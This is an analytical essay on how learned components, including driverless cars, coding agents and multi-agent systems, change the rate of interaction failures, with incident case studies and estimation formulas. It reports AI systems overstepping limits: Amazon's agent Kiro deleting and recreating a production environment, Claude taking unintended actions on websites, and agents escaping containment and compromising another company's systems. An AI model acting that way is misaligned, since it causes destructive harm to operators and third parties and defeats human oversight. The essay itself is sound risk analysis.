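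Google's pipeline is evidence that age is not the whole explanation. It was one of the company's oldest, yet more than a third of the failures over its history were related to machine learning. Huyen expects the share of such failures to rise as tools mature and prevent more of the ordinary ones. Their share could rise in this way without any increase in their rate.

Learned components may also have the problems of a new product for longer than conventional ones. Murphy and Underwood point out that a provider can change a model or its instructions without changing the model's name, so a customer who sends the same question two hours later may be using a different system. If providers keep replacing their models, some of those problems could return with each replacement, even in a long-running service.

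Microsoft could separate the two effects with records it already has, by comparing incidents at its generally available AI services with those at conventional services launched at about the same time. It would then need to check whether the differences in detection and repair shrink as both groups get older.

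## Learned components that take actions: cars, coding agents and groups of agents

The AI services and medical devices in these records mostly return an answer, such as a paragraph of text or a measurement from a scan, and a person or another program decides what to do with it. Other learned components act directly. A driverless car steers and brakes, and a coding agent (a language model connected to software tools) edits files and runs commands on a company's servers.

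A component that takes actions chooses which interfaces to use, whereas engineers who install a fraud detector decide which program will receive its scores. A coding agent with 20 available commands can start a task with any of 3.2 million (20⁵) five-command sequences, and each command may affect a different system. A conventional script can run the same commands, but anyone can read it beforehand to see which ones it may run. The only complete list of commands an agent may run is the list of all those its permissions allow. An agent's actions also change the systems that supply its next inputs, so an early mistake can distort every later choice.

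### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best data because their operators record miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies heavily on trained models in its driving software. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes its crashes per million miles beside an estimate for human drivers in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
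|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports. Waymo raises the figure for all injuries to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The serious-injury rate for Waymo's cars is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. The 95% range for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be as high as 0.032 per million miles, which is still less than a sixth of the human rate. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the human figures leave out freeways.

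These are real rates, but they don't show how much learned components add, because they compare Waymo with human drivers, and no fleet of similar size runs on hand-written rules alone. The figures also don't separate interaction failures from component failures, and the mix of crash types is a poor guide to that split. Front-to-rear crashes, in which two drivers misjudge each other's speed or intentions, make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only about 17% of those expected from human drivers. Waymo still has about half as many of them per mile as people do. Their share is higher only because other crashes, especially at intersections, fell much further.

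### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Crash rates also exclude failures in which nothing collides. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes. Waymo (2026) explained the stoppages in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for an answer. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests than usual, and answers took longer. Some cars stood waiting at intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most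 areas the next day.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it apparently confused stops with cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Waymo adds that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

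Much of this was ordinary queueing. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute (the numbers are invented). If 6 requests arrive each minute, most cars get an answer quickly. If 12 arrive, the backlog grows by 2 every minute. After 55 minutes, 110 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 11 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that poor handling of the queue could have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone would have. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car cannot leave even after it gets its answer, so staff may need to free the cars in a particular order. A backlog also stalled Amazon's server-rental service in October 2025, with no learned component involved.

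The uncertainty that led to the requests presumably came from the learned part, though Waymo doesn't say which part of its software generates the requests. All the cars ran much the same software, so many of them requested help for the same reason on the same evening. A hand-written signal detector that requested help when its confidence fell below a threshold could have produced the same surge.

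Learning may have had a less direct effect by encouraging Waymo to add the confirmation step, which the company says it introduced as a precaution during its early deployment. Engineers have more reason to take such a precaution when they cannot tell from the code what a car will do at an unfamiliar intersection. As Perrow would expect, the precaution also caused trouble, because it made hundreds of cars depend on the same remote staff.

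Waymo's fixes mostly address its cars' dependence on remote staff at dark traffic lights. An alert now warns the company when requests about dark lights surge, and staff can mark a region as having a blackout. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars told about a regional outage don't need to contact remote staff at dark lights.

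The stoppage was an interaction failure, because the cars waited as designed and the staff answered requests at a pace that was adequate on normal days. The delayed ambulance and the suspended service arguably make it an interaction accident. But this classification depends on what the cars' specification required. Smith has campaigned for the engineering standard on automated driving to set a minimum for how safely a car must stop when it cannot continue. If Waymo's specification had required its cars to leave the traffic lane before waiting, every car that waited in a lane would have been a component failure.

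Learning played an even smaller part in a later traffic jam. In July 2026, Waymo's electric cars idled in holiday gridlock in San Francisco until their batteries ran out, and then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The dead cars worsened the same gridlock that had drained their batteries, and this would have happened with any driving software.

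### Closed freeway lanes

Some of Waymo's recalls suggest interactions inside the driving software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes 13 cars that drove into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. Seven did so on one day by driving between the cones that closed a lane. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The filing does not give the number of cars affected by each cause.

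A failure to recognise cones is a component failure, but the wrong priority looks more like an interaction between two sensible functions, avoiding hazards and staying out of closed lanes. An earlier recall may have had a similar cause. Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus moved off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions in its description of the defect that Waymo had designed features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. By contrast, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that detected a flooded lane on a fast road and slowed down but did not stop, which looks like a component failure.

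All 13 entries into construction zones happened on only three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same road layout, so the 13 entries are weaker evidence than 13 independent failures would be. The good record is limited evidence for the same reason. A new road layout or a bad update could affect thousands of cars at once, and an average over past miles would not reveal that risk.

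Waymo updated the software in June and returned to the freeways on 25 June, but the repair did not last. Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). None caused a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026), and Waymo restricted freeway driving elsewhere too. It then recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways.

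Waymo's difficulty fits the expectation that faults in learned components take longer to repair, but it is unclear from the June filing whether training or hand-written priorities caused the mistakes. Recognising every arrangement of cones and police cars is also harder than fixing a race condition like Amazon's.

### Kiro and the misconfigured role

A coding agent can reach many more systems than a car can. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, went down for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the interruption. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose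 to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the changes, although Amazon normally required a second person's approval.

Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which serve customers.

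The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December event are compatible. Amazon does not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times included Amazon's explanation about permissions. Under the classification test, the role was a component failure because it allowed more than Amazon intended. But the interruption also required a tool that would choose deletion and a procedure that let the tool act without review. If Kiro had made a small edit instead, the broad role would have stayed harmless, as Power Peg did for years at Knight Capital. The event was therefore an interaction failure that began with a component failure. It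 probably wasn't an interaction accident, since the service was minor and no customers contacted Amazon about it.

The two sides mostly disagree about how much a coding agent adds to the risk. Amazon is right that an engineer or a conventional script with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't establish how often each would do so. The rate of such failures per change is w × d, where w is the share of changes made under a role that is too broad, and d is the chance that such a change deletes something vital.

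Suppose, using invented numbers, that w is 1%, and that d is 1 in 100,000 for engineers and 1 in 10,000 for an agent. Engineers would then cause one such failure per 10 million changes, and agents one per million. Amazon's statement that any tool could have caused the failure would be true, even though the agent made it ten times as likely. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no counts of changes or failures. Its new review requirement doesn't show that AI was to blame, because a second person could also catch an engineer's mistake.

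### Advice from an outdated wiki

In March 2026, Amazon disputed another Financial Times report suggesting that AI-written code had caused several outages of its online shop within about a week. It said that the outages were unrelated and that none involved AI-written code. In one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

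By Amazon's account, this was probably an interaction failure. The tool drew on the wiki page it had, the engineer followed the advice, and other systems failed to contain the result. The page was outdated, but that could do no damage until somebody acted on it. The tool only gave advice and did not choose which interface to use. An engineer who read the wiki directly could have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed that the page was old. How much the AI tool added to the risk depends on how often engineers notice this, which Amazon's statement does not cover.

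In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Isolated reports like this do not show how often such actions occur.

### Failures in groups of agents

Developers also build systems from several language-model agents, such as one that plans, one that writes code and one that tests it. Researchers can run these systems thousands of times and record every message. Cemri and colleagues (2025) produced the best-known collection of these records. It contains 1,642 annotated records of runs from seven systems and classifies failures into 14 types, according to Ishfaq and Melo (2026) in *ToMAS*. The types include flaws in a system's design, misalignment between agents and weak checking of results. Most of the failures came from specifications and coordination rather than weaknesses in the underlying model.

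The label "misalignment between agents" covers several things, so this is weaker evidence of interaction failures than it sounds. Ishfaq and Melo searched the traces with this label for cases in which one agent misjudged what another knew or intended. Of the 423 traces in their first selection, they set aside 258 because the trouble lay in the protocol between an assistant and a partner that only executed code. These are interface problems between a learned component and what is essentially a conventional program. Among 242 traces from other systems, they found only 39 clear cases of one agent misjudging another.

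One of the 39 closely resembles the mismatches between conventional cloud systems. A coding agent put a time in hours and minutes into a scheduling field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. The testing agent should have checked the format before testing the schedule.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that debate a question over several rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 (49%) ended with a wrong answer. The researchers analysed 3,211 of these and found that 94.9% included a failure to recover from a mistake and 83.4% included a failure in reaching agreement. The 94.9% figure is less informative than it looks, because a group that makes a mistake and ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover.

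Their comparison with 500 successful runs is more useful. Of the successful runs, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed runs, but coordination failures appeared in 14% of successful runs and 53% of failed ones. Individual mistakes were common in these debates whatever the outcome, and how the group handled them mattered more.

When Pitre and colleagues compared groups of three and seven agents on the same questions, the larger groups did not fail significantly less often. If agents were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote among three would be wrong on 21.6% of questions, and among seven on 12.6%. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed more correct minority answers. Letting agents search relevant documents had a much larger effect, reducing the failure rate on two sets of questions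 from 74.6% to 36.4%. The groups used open-weight models, some of them small, so stronger models might fail less often and in different ways.

### Which agent was responsible?

After a conventional interaction failure, engineers can usually trace which step caused what, even if it takes days. This is harder with groups of agents. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with every input and output recorded. Experts marked the agent or module responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. The best automatic method could re-run the system from a chosen step to check whether it had found the cause. When given the correct answer to the task, it identified the right agent in 66.7% of cases and the right step in 33.3%. Without the answer, the figures were 60.6% and 27.6%.

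One of the three systems had a single agent with separate modules for planning and using tools. The best method found the decisive step in 34.1% of that system's failures, about as often as in the systems with several agents. The difficulty of finding this step may therefore come less from the number of agents than from long chains of steps written in natural language.

The benchmark's definition also assumes that every failure has a single culprit. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, the experts assign the failure to the checker. That helps a developer decide what to repair. But both mistakes were necessary for the failure, so it could equally be classed as an interaction failure. The benchmark's labels therefore cannot be used to work out what share of failures were interaction failures.

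### One agent or several on the same task

Researchers can test whether interactions between agents add failures by giving the same task to one agent and to a group. The comparison is fair only if both use the same amount of computing, because a group of five agents may do better than one simply by making five attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, at least one of five will succeed 97% of the time. A single model that makes five attempts and picks the best therefore has a large advantage over one attempt, provided it can recognise a correct answer.

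Ishfaq and Melo summarise earlier experiments of this kind. With equal budgets, the simpler system generally performed better, and repeated attempts by one model often matched or beat a group. Adding agents could also make results worse as the work of coordinating them grew. These findings suggest that the drawbacks of interfaces between agents can outweigh the benefits of extra checking.

As with the pricing agents, both sides of the comparison use learned components, so these experiments do not measure how much learned components add to interaction accidents. A conventional control would need a hand-written program that answers the same medical questions or repairs the same software from a written complaint, and for most such tasks nobody can write one. The 49% failure rate in Pitre and colleagues' debates also depends on the questions they chose, and would be lower with easier questions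 even if the agents interacted in the same way. Researchers count a wrong answer as a failure in these experiments, whereas the baseline studies counted outages, bug reports and recalls from systems in daily use.

One of the experiments that Ishfaq and Melo cite provides a partial control. It used an "agentless" pipeline to repair software, in which programmers set the sequence of steps in advance and the model only supplies the content of each. The pipeline achieved some of the best results among open-source systems on a standard test, at a lower cost. Comparing such a pipeline with an agent that uses the same model and has the same permissions would show how much risk comes from letting the model choose its own interfaces. For Kiro, the equivalent test would count how often the pipeline and agent versions each delete something they should have kept.

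## Estimating the marginal increase

Outage records, recalls and crash rates rarely include a comparison between a learned component and a conventional program that does the same job, so we have to estimate the marginal increase. The estimate depends heavily on what would do the job if the learned component did not.

### Compared with what?

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, defines incremental loss as the loss with the system minus the loss under a stated alternative. The result can be negative. The alternative is usually that a conventional program does the task, a person does it, or nobody does.

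Suppose a learned component that handles refund requests has 6 interaction failures per 100,000 requests, while a rule-based program would have 4 and staff using the same systems would have 9 (all figures are invented). The component has 50% more failures than the program would and a third fewer than the staff would. If the company had never handled such requests before, all 6 failures are new.

The marginal increase is defined relative to a conventional program, because only that comparison isolates the effect of learning. But for many tasks nobody can write such a program. A regulator deciding whether to allow robotaxis would also find the comparison with human drivers more useful, because people would otherwise do the driving.

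The estimate also depends on the unit of exposure. *R-BED* separates everything an activity puts at risk from the part that the AI's output influences. If a bank processes 1 million payments, its fraud model influences 50,000 of them, and 5 failures occur, the failure rate is 5 per million for all payments, or 100 per million for those the model influenced.

### The effect of one more part

Installing a learned component often adds a part to the system, and any new part creates possible interactions. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 20 parts have 190 pairs. A 21st part adds 20 more, an increase of 10.5%, whether or not it is learned.

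Suppose each pair causes one interaction failure every 10 years. The 20 parts then have 19 failures a year, and a conventional 21st part raises this to 21. If the new part is learned and its interfaces fail three times as often, the total is 25. A company that compared its records from before and after adding the learned part would see a rise of 32%, from 19 to 25. Only the rise from 21 to 25, or 19%, comes from the part being learned.

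The number of larger combinations grows faster. Possible groups of three, for example, increase from 1,140 to 1,330, or 16.7%. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when several agents work together, so a system of safe agents is not necessarily safe. But the number of failures need not grow as fast as the number of outcomes. In most of the data Kuhn and colleagues collected, one or two conditions were enough to trigger a failure.

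A learned component can also reduce the number of parts. If it replaces five of the 20, the system has 16 parts and 120 pairs, 37% fewer pairs. The 15 pairs that include the learned component would have to fail about 5.7 times as often as the others to bring the total number of interaction failures back to its old level. Bianchi and colleagues describe this kind of change in machine translation, where early systems had separate steps for tasks such as identifying parts of speech and a single neural network now does everything.

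They add that each of the old steps had checks that could stop an error before it spread, but the single network has none. Kroll and colleagues warn that treating a large model as one component only seems to reduce interactions, because the model combines a vast number of components, inputs and human decisions. Mistakes inside it would count as component failures, so the number of recorded interaction failures could fall without the system becoming safer.

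Backup parts can reduce failures, but *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that copying the last agent in a chain cannot hide an error that every copy receives from an earlier agent. Suppose the first agent errs on 2% of tasks and the last agent on 10% of the rest, for a total of 11.8%. A majority vote among three copies of the last agent would reduce the total to 4.7% if the copies erred independently, but no number of copies could bring it below 2%.

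### An estimate from interfaces

Let s be the share of baseline interaction failures that arise at the interfaces that become learned, and suppose those interfaces then fail k times as often. If the baseline rate is R, failures at those interfaces rise from sR to ksR, and the remaining (1 − s)R stay the same. The new total is R(1 + s(k − 1)), a relative increase of s(k − 1). The values below are illustrations, not measurements.

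| Share of failures at the affected interfaces (s) | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.5% | +2.5% | +5% | +20% | +45% |
| 20% | −10% | +10% | +20% | +80% | +180% |
| 50% | −25% | +25% | +50% | +200% | +450% |

The 21st part belongs to 20 of the 210 pairs, so its share of pairs, s, is 9.5%. If k is 3, interaction failures rise by 19%, as before. They double when k is 1 + 1/s, which is 6 if s is 20% and 21 if s is 5%.

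The effect on total incidents is much smaller. Interaction failures made up 20% of the cloud incidents that Tang and colleagues examined, so with s at 20% and k at 2, a 20% rise in interaction failures increases total incidents by only 4%.

A 20% rise in interaction failures is hard to detect. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so a company would have to observe about 220 interaction failures with the conventional version and 264 with the learned one before the difference reached two standard errors. If a conventional service averages one interaction failure every 10 years, that takes about 2,200 service-years of each version.

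No one has measured k directly. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives several reasons to expect it to be above 1. Training data can never include every input. Models also tend to make more mistakes in rare situations, and they can learn the wrong cue. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A medical imaging model trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital with different patients, much as Ariane 4's software failed on Ariane 5.

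Safeguards can have the same weakness. A driver-assistance system meant only for good weather might use a camera to check for fog, and if a learned component interprets the picture, the check will sometimes be wrong. But the National Academies expect designers to plan for such errors. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down until it can. The value of k depends on the surrounding system as well as the model. It could be below 1 where a learned component can handle data that a rigid program would reject.

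The formula also assumes that adding a model doesn't affect the other interfaces. But retraining a model can change any of its answers, and a silent error can pass through several steps before it causes a failure, so failures may rise at those interfaces too. Companies may also choose to install models where conventional programs already perform worst, which would make s larger than an estimate based on the number of interfaces.

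The formula works least well for agents that choose their own interfaces. If an agent starts using a system that the old program never touched, the baseline contains no failures from that connection, so the formula leaves out every failure there. One would have to add them separately. If they equalled 10% of the baseline, the total increase would be s(k − 1) + 10%.

### An estimate from incident records

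Incident records allow another estimate that doesn't require k. If a share f of the incidents in a mixed system are specific to learning, and all the others would have happened anyway, the increase is the ratio of extra incidents to baseline incidents, f/(1 − f). This is below 100% whenever f is below one half.

Papasian and Underwood found that most outages in a large Google pipeline were not specific to machine learning, which implies that learning less than doubled the number of outages. McGlohon reports that 30% of those outages were specific to machine learning, which implies that learning added 43% to the number that would have occurred without it. Huyen's count leaves 37.5% for machine learning, which implies an increase of 60%.

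For Microsoft's AI services, one might use the 14.5% of severe incidents that involved invalid results, which gives an increase of 17%. However, this figure classifies incidents by symptom rather than cause. The faulty graphics processors that Chen, Yan and colleagues describe could also fail in a conventional service that used them, and excluding such cases would lower the estimate.

Other incidents had a different symptom but could not have happened without a model. Failures to deploy a model made up 12.0% of the severe incidents, and failures of the interface through which customers adapt models made up another 9.3%. Adding both to the invalid results brings f to 35.8% and the rise to 56%. That may be too high, because a conventional service could also fail to deploy new software. The estimated rise is therefore 17% or 56%, depending on which incidents count as specific to learning.

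Assuming that every incident not specific to learning would have happened anyway can make the estimated increase too low or too high. Suppose 30 of 100 incidents are specific to learning. If the other 70 would all have happened anyway, the increase is 43%. But if a quarter of those 70 happened only because the model needed extra data and hardware, the baseline is 52.5 incidents and the increase is 90%. Incident records also never include failures that the model prevented. If all 70 would have happened anyway and a conventional version would have had 20 more failures, the baseline is 90 and the increase is only 11%.

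This formula also counts incidents of every kind. The increase in interaction failures could be larger or smaller than the increase in the total.

### Longer repairs

Total disruption is the number of incidents multiplied by their average duration. On average, Microsoft's AI incidents took 1.72 times as long to mitigate as its conventional ones. If learned components raise the number of incidents by 17% and every incident takes 1.72 times as long, disruption rises by 102%. If only the extra incidents take longer, it rises by 29%.

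The table repeats both calculations for the other values of f. The rows based on Google are especially rough because they apply Microsoft's repair times to Google's outages.

| Basis for f | f | Rise in frequency | Rise in disruption if all incidents take longer | Rise in disruption if only extra incidents take longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, invalid results | 14.5% | 17% | 102% | 29% |
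| Google, McGlohon | 30% | 43% | 146% | 74% |
| Microsoft, with model deployment and adaptation | 35.8% | 56% | 168% | 96% |
| Google, Huyen | 37.5% | 60% | 176% | 103% |

Repairs took longer at Microsoft's AI services for every kind of fix, which supports the higher estimates. But many of those services were new, so part of the delay may disappear as they mature. Average repair time is also an imperfect measure of disruption, because minor incidents took the longest to resolve. Engineers often left them open, and few customers may have noticed.

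### Why the increase might be modest

Leveson holds that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. If so, the effect on accidents of replacing a program with a model depends on what the component controls and what safeguards surround it. Kroll and colleagues take the same approach to AI systems and conclude that they are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment".

This approach doesn't always imply a small increase. In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, Leveson says that unsafe control most often happens because the controller has a wrong picture of the process it controls, as when a driver does not see a pedestrian. Companies often use learned components to supply the controller's picture.

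Leveson would also object to estimating the increase with formulas. She writes that virtually every accident she examined involved a system whose risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. She mainly criticizes combining the failure probabilities of components as if they were independent, which leaves out interactions. The formulas here avoid that mistake because they start from failures of whole systems, but they give averages, which cannot show that a particular system is safe.

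In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that existing safety methods will work for AI too. These include fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong; circuit breakers, which stop it when a measurement passes a set limit; the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access it needs; and making actions reversible. They expect companies to adopt such controls because badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable, and they expect regulation to fill the gaps. They point out that Waymo, which had a cautious reputation, outlasted its more aggressive competitor Cruise.

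They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly, leaving time to find faults. One of their examples is a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it relied partly on information that would come too late in practice. The example shows why hospitals should be cautious, but they were already using the tool when the fault was found.

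The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reduce accidents only if companies use them. Least privilege or a second reviewer would probably have stopped Amazon's coding agent Kiro from deleting a customer-facing system. The incident supports their claim that ordinary methods work, but not their expectation that companies will apply them in time.

Kapoor and Narayanan name three ways their optimism could prove wrong. Companies might race to deploy AI without adequate control, one company's agent might run almost every consumer device, or an agent might escape and copy itself. The last has a partial precedent. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's production systems. In a later essay, mainly about misuse,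 *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say they do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default.

### Why it might be large

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argues that many AI applications may be "even more susceptible to normal accidents" than nuclear power or aviation. The internal workings of AI systems are hard to understand, so operators may not be able to tell whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or something else. The systems also often act too fast for people to step in. Operators learn less from near misses, because it may be unclear what counts as one in an AI system.

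Maas makes exceptions for two kinds of use. Courts and other slow-moving organisations can catch an algorithm's mistakes before acting on them. In healthcare, transport and infrastructure, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, which encourages them to share lessons. Neither exception covers a battlefield, where each side gains from speed and may deceive the other's systems.

The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is smaller than the two conclusions suggest, because they exclude military AI from their analysis. The increase could be modest in hospitals and large in combat, even with similar models. The main disagreement is about commercial uses, such as trading or cybersecurity, where speed brings an advantage but mistakes do serious damage. The circuit breakers that exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash show that regulators can slow such systems down, at least after an accident.

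Bianchi and colleagues add two properties of AI to Perrow's theory. AI models are much easier to obtain than nuclear reactors, and they are incomplete, meaning they work only up to a certain level of accuracy. In 2023 they conceded that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, because few systems linked several models. This is less true now that developers have built groups of agents and given models direct access to software tools.

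Their conclusion that an AI accident is "only a matter of time" does not show that learned components greatly increase the accident rate. If accidents happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one within time t is 1 − e^(−λt). This approaches 1 as t grows for any rate above zero, including that of conventional software.

Barkett and colleagues describe how pressure to release products and a record without disasters can lead companies to accept more and more risk. One of their cases is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to faulty sensor data. That software was conventional, so this drift towards risk does not depend on learned components. Barkett and colleagues argue that it is more acute at AI companies, which are young and lack mature safety standards. They say their cases establish how such drift works, not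 how often it ends in disaster. If they are right, AI would bring more accidents because of who builds it and how fast, even if k were 1.

### Rare, very large losses

A small change in the failure rate matters less than a change in the chance of an enormous loss. Suppose a company has 100 interaction failures a year. Nearly all cost $10,000, but one in 1,000 costs $50 million. The ordinary failures cost about $1 million a year, and the rare ones average $5 million a year. If a learned component causes 17% more ordinary failures, it adds about $170,000 a year. If it instead doubles the chance that a failure costs $50 million, it adds an average of $5 million a year, even though the number of failures stays the same.

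The company could not easily tell from its records that the rate of enormous losses had doubled. Over 10 years, it would expect one such loss at the old rate and two at the new one. The chance of seeing none would still be 14% at the new rate, compared with 37% at the old one.

Losses from conventional software can be concentrated in a small number of incidents. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) examined losses from blockchain programs that hold people's money and found that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the total. Attackers caused many of these losses, so the losses are not a sample of interaction accidents. The paper also reports that the losses follow a power law. Its test of fit gives p < 0.001, which would normally count against that distribution, but the concentration of losses doesn't depend on the fit.

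*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, reports that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. It warns that rare, severe events could come to account for most of the expected loss if companies do little to control extreme risks. In one of its examples, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false statements by an AI search feature that allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

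The largest of 1,000 incidents will usually be worse than the largest of 100, even if each incident has the same chance of being severe. For example, if losses above any given size are four times as common as losses above twice that size, ten times as many incidents make the largest loss about 3.2 times as large. Larger maximum losses therefore do not necessarily mean that individual incidents have become more dangerous.

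When nobody has enough data to estimate extreme losses, *R-BED* recommends a stress test. The owner describes a severe but plausible event, such as a bad update to a model that hundreds of services share, and works out whether the organisation could withstand it. The test doesn't require a probability, but it also doesn't estimate the marginal increase.

### More use

The number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the amount of use. If the rate falls by 30% while use grows tenfold, failures rise sevenfold. If use doubles every year for three years, the rate must fall by 87.5% to keep the number of failures constant.

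Speed has a similar effect, as Bianchi and colleagues point out. Suppose a clerk and a model each make a mistake on 1% of requests. A clerk who handles 50 requests a day makes one mistake every two days, while a model that handles 5,000 makes 50 a day. If both apply the same outdated rule and a supervisor checks their work each evening, the clerk can affect up to 50 customers before the check and the model up to 5,000.

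Growth in use also raises the chance of a loss that many companies share. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models companies that rely on the same software service, where one misbehaving AI agent could disrupt the service for all of them. The model also works for accidents if we replace its measure of misbehaviour with the amount of use, X. If incidents occur at rate λ per use, and each has a probability c of spreading to every company, the chance of at least one shared loss is 1 − e^(−cλX).

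Suppose there is one incident per million uses, and one in every 1,000 incidents spreads and causes a shared loss. With 100 million uses a year, the annual chance of at least one shared loss is 9.5%. A 17% rise in the incident rate increases that chance to 11.0%, while a tenfold rise in use increases it to 63%. If the incident rate halved as use grew tenfold, the chance would still be 39%.

The share of this growth attributed to learned components depends on what they are compared with. If they take over work that programs already did, and the amount of work stays the same, only the change in the rate and severity of failures counts. If they do work that nobody did before, every failure adds to the total, even if no conventional program could have done the work as reliably.
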